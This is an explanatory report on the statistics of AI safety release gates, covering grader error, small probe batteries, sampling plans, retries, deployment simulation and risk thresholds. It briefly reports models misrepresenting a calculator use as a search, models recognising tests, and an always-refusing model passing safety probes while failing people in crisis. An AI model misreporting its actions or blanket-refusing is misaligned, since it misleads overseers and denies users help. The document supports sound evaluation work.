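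Weak graders cause a worse problem because they let bad systems pass. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of customer-facing transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Suppose a grader fails 20% of bad answers and never fails a good one. A system that gives bad answers 20% of the time would then pass the twelve-probe gate 61% of the time, instead of 7% with a perfect grader. Even a system that gave only bad answers would pass 7% of the time, so passing all twelve probes would not rule out any failure rate at the 95% confidence level.

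The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by Se + Sp − 1. For a grader that is right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, this divisor is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task, uses a grader that reports too many violations. The paper gives the uncorrected rate as its main result and uses the corrected rate to check how much grader error could matter.

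### Why twelve verdicts are too few

If the grader catches 90% of failures and correctly passes 98% of successes, one recorded failure in twelve runs gives a corrected failure rate of 7.2%. No recorded failures gives −2.3%, which is impossible. The correction formula needs a large sample, and it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it can't justify passing a candidate that failed one probe under zero tolerance.

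Twelve verdicts are also too few to measure how often the grader errs, even if a person checks them all. By the bound for a clean run, a grader that passes twelve good answers out of twelve could still be failing up to 22% of good answers. The developer would also learn little about the grader's sensitivity, the share of bad answers it catches, because a good system often gives no bad answers in twelve runs.

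To show with 95% confidence that a grader wrongly fails less than 2% of good answers, a developer must test it on at least 149 good answers, and it must pass them all. The developer also needs a separate set of bad answers to measure the grader's sensitivity, the share of bad answers it fails.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled cases to test a model that judges whether points from two reviewers are similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. A grader that passed 91 of 94 good answers would have a false-failure rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9%. A flawless system's chance of passing all twelve probes could then be from about 32% to 88%. The study accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing the sensitivity and specificity at random 10,000 times and recalculating the corrected rate each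 time.

The labelled answers must also resemble those in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a convenient sample gives misleading error rates if the grader has more trouble with some kinds of content. Adversarial probes are likely to produce borderline answers, so a grader's record on ordinary conversations may overstate its accuracy on the probes. It's safer to label answers to the probes themselves, collected from many runs and several systems.

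### A probe that refusal always passes

A grader can apply its rule perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Many safety tests check only whether the model refused, but according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), they should check whether it did the right thing with a given input.

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a test that checks whether a model refuses conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses them all could score well, yet it would give no support to someone in a crisis and wouldn't direct them to human help, which Anthropic counts as a failure in itself. A model that responded with care and suggested where to get help could fail the same test.

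If no failures are allowed, only a model that always refuses is certain to pass twelve probes that call for refusal. Anthropic recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. Adding twelve harmless requests would make the model that always refuses fail, but a system with a 5% failure rate would then fail the 24-probe battery 71% of the time if still no failures were allowed.

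Single questions miss other faults because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model may handle the first message well but the fifth badly. Anthropic also notes that results can depend on small choices, such as the order of options in a multiple-choice question. It advises developers to check AI graders against human experts and to have subject specialists define what a good response is.

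### Replaying real conversations

Even well-graded adversarial probes may poorly predict behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative called Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations with its current model, removes the last answer from each, has the candidate model write a new one, and counts the bad answers. After release, it counts them again in real conversations to check the forecast.

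Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested simulated deployment on about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They compared it with OpenAI's standard test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), and the standard test did so in seven (54%), about the rate expected by chance.

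The comparison uses only 13 cases. If the two methods were equally good and the cases were independent, a gap at least this large would occur between 3% and 6% of the time, according to a McNemar test. The 13 cases also exclude smaller changes, and a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same gave forecasts that were about as accurate overall.

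The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but one was too low by a factor of 21. That forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with its real answers. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this comparison, so they came from the simulation rather than from changes in what people asked. Without these errors, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

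The same GPT-5 grader judged the answers before and after release. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation predicted the grader's verdicts, but the forecast and the verdicts could be wrong in the same way.

Real conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly all tasks in traditional tests such as SWE-bench. Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

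Twelve ordinary conversations would be almost useless as a gate. At a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 answers, calculator hacking would appear in such a small sample only 0.4% of the time. Even the full simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI therefore keeps its adversarial tests for rare, serious failures and uses the simulation to estimate how common other failures will be.

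### Diagnosing a failed probe

When a candidate fails a probe, three checks help to locate the fault:

1. **Repeat the probe on the reference.** Run it at least ten times on each system. If both fail about equally often, the candidate is probably no worse on this probe, although the two may share a fault. If the reference passes all ten runs, its failure rate on the probe is probably below 26%.
2. **Regrade the answers by hand.** The reader should know the subject but not which system wrote each answer. If the reader accepts answers that the grader failed, the grader is at fault, or its instructions are unclear.
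3. **Test a known good answer.** Someone who has seen only the probe, and not the grading rule, should write it. If the grader rejects it, the probe or the rule needs repair. If nobody can write an answer that experts accept, the probe may have no right answer.

This order saves work because reruns take less effort than expert review. A gate with a "manual review" verdict, like AGO's, allows these checks before the final decision.

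Rereading only the failed answers introduces a bias, because verdicts can then change only from fail to pass. The developer should also reread a random sample of passed answers from both systems.

Discarding probes carries a similar risk. A developer who looks for faults only in probes that the candidate failed, and drops each doubtful one, can get almost any candidate through the gate. It's better to decide in advance what counts as a faulty probe, then repair or replace any faulty ones for both systems and run both again. If the reference passes a probe, a blind reader agrees that the candidate's answers are bad, and the grader accepts a good answer, the candidate's failure is a real fault.

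## Recalibrating the twelve-probe gate

Suppose a developer's reference fails 5% of its runs, and the gate still allows no failures on twelve adversarial probes. This gate rejects an equally good candidate 46% of the time. To build a better gate, the developer has to measure the reference's failure rate, decide what rate is too high, and choose acceptable chances of rejecting a candidate as good as the reference and of passing one that fails too often.

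### Measuring the reference

The developer first runs the reference through the battery many times, as if it were the candidate. The table shows typical results after one, ten and fifty passes through the battery, assuming all runs are independent and have the same failure rate. The last column converts each interval into the chance of passing the gate.

| Runs | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate | Chance of passing the gate |
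|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0% to 24% | 4% to 100% |
| 12 | 1 | 1.5% to 35% | 0.5% to 84% |
| 120 | 6 | 2.3% to 10.5% | 26% to 76% |
| 600 | 30 | 3.5% to 7.0% | 42% to 65% |

Running the battery once gives almost no information about the reference. Even after 600 runs, the developer can't tell whether the reference would pass the gate more or less than half the time.

These are Wilson intervals, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The more familiar error bar, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the observed rate p, has zero width after a clean run. A reference with a 5% failure rate passes all twelve probes 54% of the time, so this error bar would exclude the true rate more than half the time. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals of this kind contained the true rate 92.5% of the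 time instead of the intended 95%.

The developer can also count clean runs directly. If 27 of 50 runs through the battery are clean, the reference's chance of passing is between 40% and 67%. This estimate holds even if some probes are harder than others or tend to fail together.

A developer whose candidates come from new training runs should expect more flips than a self-comparison shows. Schröder ran the untrained model against itself on the original 889-question exam and found no flips, so later flips had to come from differences between models. But retraining on the same data with a different random seed changed many answers. On the 2,340-question exam, one retrained model and its original differed on 144 questions, split 87 to 57.

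### Allowing one or two failures

The simplest repair is to allow some failures:

| Failures allowed in 12 | Reference (5%) passes | System failing 15% passes | System failing 20% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 88% | 44% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 74% | 56% |

Each extra failure allowed helps bad systems as well as good ones. Allowing two almost eliminates false rejections, but more than half of the systems that fail 20% of runs then pass. With twelve runs, no tolerance keeps both errors under 10% unless the bad system fails at least 39% of the time.

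### A plan for two failure rates

To do better, the developer fixes two points on the operating characteristic curve, as the National Research Council did for helmets. Suppose a system that fails 5% of runs should pass at least 95% of the time, and one that fails 15% should pass at most 5% of the time. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the two equations to solve. The chance of at most c failures in n runs is

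P(n, c, p) = Σ C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d), summed over d from 0 to c,

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which d runs fail. The developer needs P(n, c, 0.05) to be at least 0.95 and P(n, c, 0.15) to be at most 0.05. There is no direct solution, but a short program can try c = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each c, it finds the smallest n that meets the second condition and checks whether that n also meets the first. With seven failures allowed, the second condition requires 85 runs, but the reference would still fail 6.2% of the time. With eight allowed, 93 runs meet both conditions. The false rejection rate is 4.3%, and the false acceptance rate is 5.0%.

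Allowing eight failures in 93 runs (8.6%) is almost the same tolerance as allowing one in twelve (8.3%). The extra runs alone reduce the false rejection rate from 12% to 4.3% and the chance that a system with a 15% failure rate passes from 44% to 5%.

For systems with failure rates between 5% and 15%, the result still depends largely on chance. A system that fails 8% of runs passes the gate 67% of the time, and one that fails 10% passes 41% of the time. Rejecting 10% systems as reliably as 15% ones would take about 300 runs. If the developer can accept up to a 10% chance of a wrong decision, 60 runs with five failures allowed are enough to separate 5% systems from 15% ones.

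The plan also depends on the estimate of the reference's failure rate. That estimate comes from 30 failures in 600 runs, which is also consistent with a true rate of 7%. At that rate, the 93-run plan rejects the reference 20% of the time.

*AgentAssay* reports that complex agent tasks on leading models cost $5 to $15 per run, so 93 runs would cost about $470 to $1,400. It estimates that testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

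### What twelve pairs can prove

The developer could instead run both systems on the same twelve probes and compare the results probe by probe. To flag a loss, a one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level needs at least five probes where the results differ, and if there are only five, the candidate must have failed all of them. If the candidate fails 20% of runs, the reference fails 5%, and their failures are independent, the test would flag the candidate only about 4% of the time.

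Twelve pairs are no better at proving that a candidate is good enough. If a reference fails each probe 5% of the time, two of its runs will differ on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of the probes, so a flip rate of 10% is a reasonable assumption for a similar candidate. Under the formula for pairs given earlier, the smallest margin that an equally good candidate would have an 80% chance of meeting is

2.487 × √(0.10/12) = 0.23,

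or 23 percentage points. With that margin, a candidate that fails 25% of runs would count as acceptable. A margin of 5 points requires about 248 pairs.

The formula is an approximation that works poorly with so few flips. At a 10% flip rate, twelve pairs produce no flips 28% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the test would seem to prove that the systems are equal within any margin, however small. The ordinary error bar shrinks to zero after a clean run for the same reason.

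Pairing saves runs only when some probes are harder than others. If all probes have the same failure rate, the difference between two systems varies as much on shared probes as on separate ones. In the uneven pool described earlier, where nine tenths of the probes fail 1% of the time and the rest 41%, two runs of the same system disagree on only 6.6% of probes, so a 5-point margin needs about 164 pairs.

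A test's difficulty is a poor guide to its flip rate. The compressed models in Singh's sample typically flipped on 4.8% of items in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 14.0% in MMLU, a broader and easier set of exam questions. Singh calculates that a 2-point margin typically requires 749 items for GPQA and 2,164 for MMLU. A developer without enough items can declare a wider margin in advance, or report the difference and its interval without calling the systems equivalent.

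### Retries

Developers often respond to a failed test by running it again. The table compares several ways to use up to 36 runs on twelve probes, if every probe has the same failure rate:

| Rule | Reference (5%) passes | System failing 20% passes |
|---|---|---|
| One clean pass through the battery, no retries | 54% | 7% |
| At least one clean pass in three tries | 90% | 19% |
| Each probe passes at least once in three runs | over 99% | 91% |
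| Each probe passes at least twice in three runs | 92% | 27% |
| At most three failures in 36 runs | 90% | 5% |

Best of three tries prevents most of the false rejections but nearly triples the bad system's chance of passing. The last rule, which counts all the failures, works better because it passes the reference just as often and the bad system only 5% of the time. Best of three discards information, because it treats a try with one failure the same as a try with six.

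Retrying only the failed probes is much worse, since a system that fails 20% of the time rarely fails the same probe three times in a row. The opposite rule requires success on every try. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of customer-service agents for an airline, reports the chance that several attempts at a task all succeed. This is a good measure of reliability, but as a gate it is even stricter than the original. The reference would pass cleanly three times in a row only 16% of the time.

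The pooled rule passes a candidate that always fails one probe and never fails the others, because that candidate has only three failures in 36 runs. The developer can close this gap by also rejecting any candidate that fails the same probe in all three runs. The reference would break this second rule by chance only about 0.15% of the time.

Drug regulators object to retesting until the result is good. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this practice "testing into compliance". Companies must set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result, including failures.

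### Repeats or new probes

Running each of twelve probes ten times gives 120 results, but they are less informative about the system's general failure rate than 120 different probes would be. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, split the variance of an average score into two parts. For N probes drawn from a pool, with R runs of each, it is

(B + W/R)/N.

B is the variance of the failure rate between probes. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the probes, where p is a probe's failure rate, and it measures how much results change when the same probe is run again. Repeating the same probes reduces only the noise from W, while adding new probes reduces the noise from both.

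In the uneven pool, B is 0.0144 and W is 0.0331. The standard errors are:

- 12 probes, one run each: 6.3 points
- 12 probes, ten runs each: 3.8 points
- 12 probes, unlimited runs: 3.5 points
- 120 probes, one run each: 2.0 points

Ten repeats therefore bring the developer close to the limit of what twelve probes can show. If the developer treats the 120 results as independent, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points, about half the true standard error for the pool's failure rate. For the failure rate on these twelve probes alone, the true standard error is 1.7 points, so the formula slightly overstates it. The intervals for 120 and 600 runs at the start of this section have the same problem if the probes differ in difficulty.

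Zhou and colleagues measured both parts of the variance by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. About 80% of the problems had the same verdict in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for the general success rate by only 14% for the typical model and 23% for the most variable one. They used a low temperature, and repeats would help more at a higher one.

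Repeats may still be worthwhile because a run usually costs less than a new probe. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per probe is √(W/B × cost of a probe/cost of a run). If writing and checking a probe costs as much as 20 runs, the best number is about seven in the uneven pool, but only two with the typical values from the programming problems. Two or three runs per probe are enough for a first estimate of B and W.

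Probes added to the gate have to test something new. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compared ways of drawing 100 school mathematics problems from a set in which each template has many variants. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. Grouping isn't always harmful, though. Drawing 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks as five from each of eight sources left the variation almost unchanged.

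*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split to the difference between two models. If the candidate fails each probe at the same rate as the reference, the difference doesn't vary from probe to probe, so repeating the probes reduces the whole error. But the developer can't assume this, because the candidate may have weak spots that the twelve probes don't cover.

### Zero tolerance for catastrophic failures

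The plans so far treat all failures alike. A developer may accept a few clumsy answers but not a single set of working instructions for a weapon, and the case for zero tolerance is much stronger for dangerous failures like the latter.

Suppose the developer accepts at most one catastrophic failure in a million runs. A system at this limit would have such a failure in only about one of every 83,000 twelve-probe tests. A system that fails this way on any probe therefore almost certainly exceeds the limit, and false rejections are too rare to matter much. Zero tolerance also gives developers a reason to aim for very low failure rates, as it may have for helmet makers.

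Twelve clean runs give almost no assurance about rare failures. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. If the limit applies to ordinary use, a system that fails when attacked may still meet it.

Industries where failures can kill many people don't demand zero risk either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent a safe landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do instead of on the probability and severity of harm, so they often have no comparable figure to derive a tolerance from.

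Graders make mistakes, so automatic rejection can block a good system, even when the rule covers only catastrophic failures. One apparent catastrophic failure should therefore pause the release until someone has checked it, and block the release if the failure is real.

### When the reference is itself unsafe

Suppose the developer's absolute limit is a 1% failure rate, the reference fails 5% of runs and the candidate fails 3%. An absolute gate rejects the candidate and leaves users with the worse system, while a relative gate promotes the candidate even though it fails three times as often as the limit allows.

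European transport regulation uses a relative rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. In AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that where AI adds to an existing risk, such as cyberattacks, it is usually better to limit the added risk than the total. The limit should be on the absolute increase rather than the percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that anyone can download. If a new model only repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk.

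The main objection is that the baseline moves. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if each release is judged against existing models, total risk could grow exponentially. It considers this especially dangerous for downloadable models, which a developer can't withdraw. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier ones can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Developers also use different baselines, including human performance, their own last model and competitors' models. If each developer uses its competitors' risks as the baseline, all of them can justify taking more risk.

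A relative gate makes sense only if the reference stays in use when the candidate is rejected. If the developer could withdraw the reference, or if the candidate is for a new use, the alternative is to release nothing, and the reference's failures don't justify accepting failures in the candidate.

The developer can combine the two kinds of gate. A candidate within the absolute limit needs to pass only a non-inferiority test against a reference system. That reference should stay fixed so that small losses don't accumulate. If the candidate and the current system both exceed the limit, the candidate should have to show a significant improvement, and its promotion should be treated as temporary. Comparing the two systems won't show whether either is good enough to keep in use, so the developer must decide that separately.

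### A split design

These considerations suggest treating severe and ordinary failures differently. Before testing, the developer writes down which failures count as severe. A single severe failure triggers an investigation. The developer judges all other failures by their rate and runs more probes if the result is unclear.

Drug makers already investigate single failures in this way. When a test result falls outside the specification, FDA requires the company to look for the cause. The laboratory first checks for its own errors, such as a faulty instrument. If it finds a clear one, a retest can replace the result. Otherwise, the investigation extends to production and may include more tests, often by a second analyst. If the investigation confirms the failure, the company should reject the batch. If it neither confirms the failure nor finds a cause, the company must still give the original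 result full weight in its decision about the batch.

In one of the agency's examples, a drug must contain between 90% and 110% of the stated dose. The first result is 89.5%, but seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1% and everything else about the batch is normal, so the company might reasonably release it. In another example, results of 80%, 85% and 105% average 90%, but that isn't enough to pass the batch, because an average doesn't show how much the results vary.

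Clean retests are weaker evidence against an initial failure when the test subject is a language model rather than a well-mixed sample. Portions of such a sample should all give nearly the same result, but a model can really fail one run and pass the next. A model that fails a severe probe 5% of the time will pass ten reruns in a row about 60% of the time. Reruns help estimate how often the failure occurs, but the failure should be discarded only if the probe, the grader or the test set-up was at fault.

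The severe category must stay narrow. If the reference fails severely in 0.1% of runs, it triggers an investigation in 1.2% of its twelve-probe tests. If the developer counts every failure as severe, the reference triggers an investigation in 46% of tests, as often as it failed the original gate.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes similar gates for language models in training. The developer sets the thresholds before the run and tests each candidate on at least 500 items. Most failed checks block promotion. A large drop in the variety of the model's outputs can be a sign of damage, but some models with this symptom were still improving, so it triggers further tests instead. The gate then blocks the candidate only if two other signs of damage are also present.

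For the ordinary failures, the developer can turn the 93-run plan into a two-stage test. In the first stage, the candidate takes 48 different probes:

- With zero to two failures, it passes.
- With seven or more, it fails.
- With three to six, it takes another 48 probes, and passes if it has at most eight failures in all 96.

Under the binomial distribution, this test rejects the reference 5.0% of the time and passes a system that fails 15% of runs 4.8% of the time. These error rates nearly match those of the 93-run plan, but the two-stage test needs only about 68 runs on average for the reference and 67 for the worse system. A sequential test could need even fewer. Systems with failure rates between those of the reference and the worse system take more runs to judge. For example, one that fails 10% of runs needs about 80 on average and passes 39% of the time.

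If the developer draws new probes for each test, the reference should take the same ones. If the reference does much worse than its usual 5%, the draw may have been unusually hard or the test set-up may be faulty. The developer should find the cause before judging the candidate.
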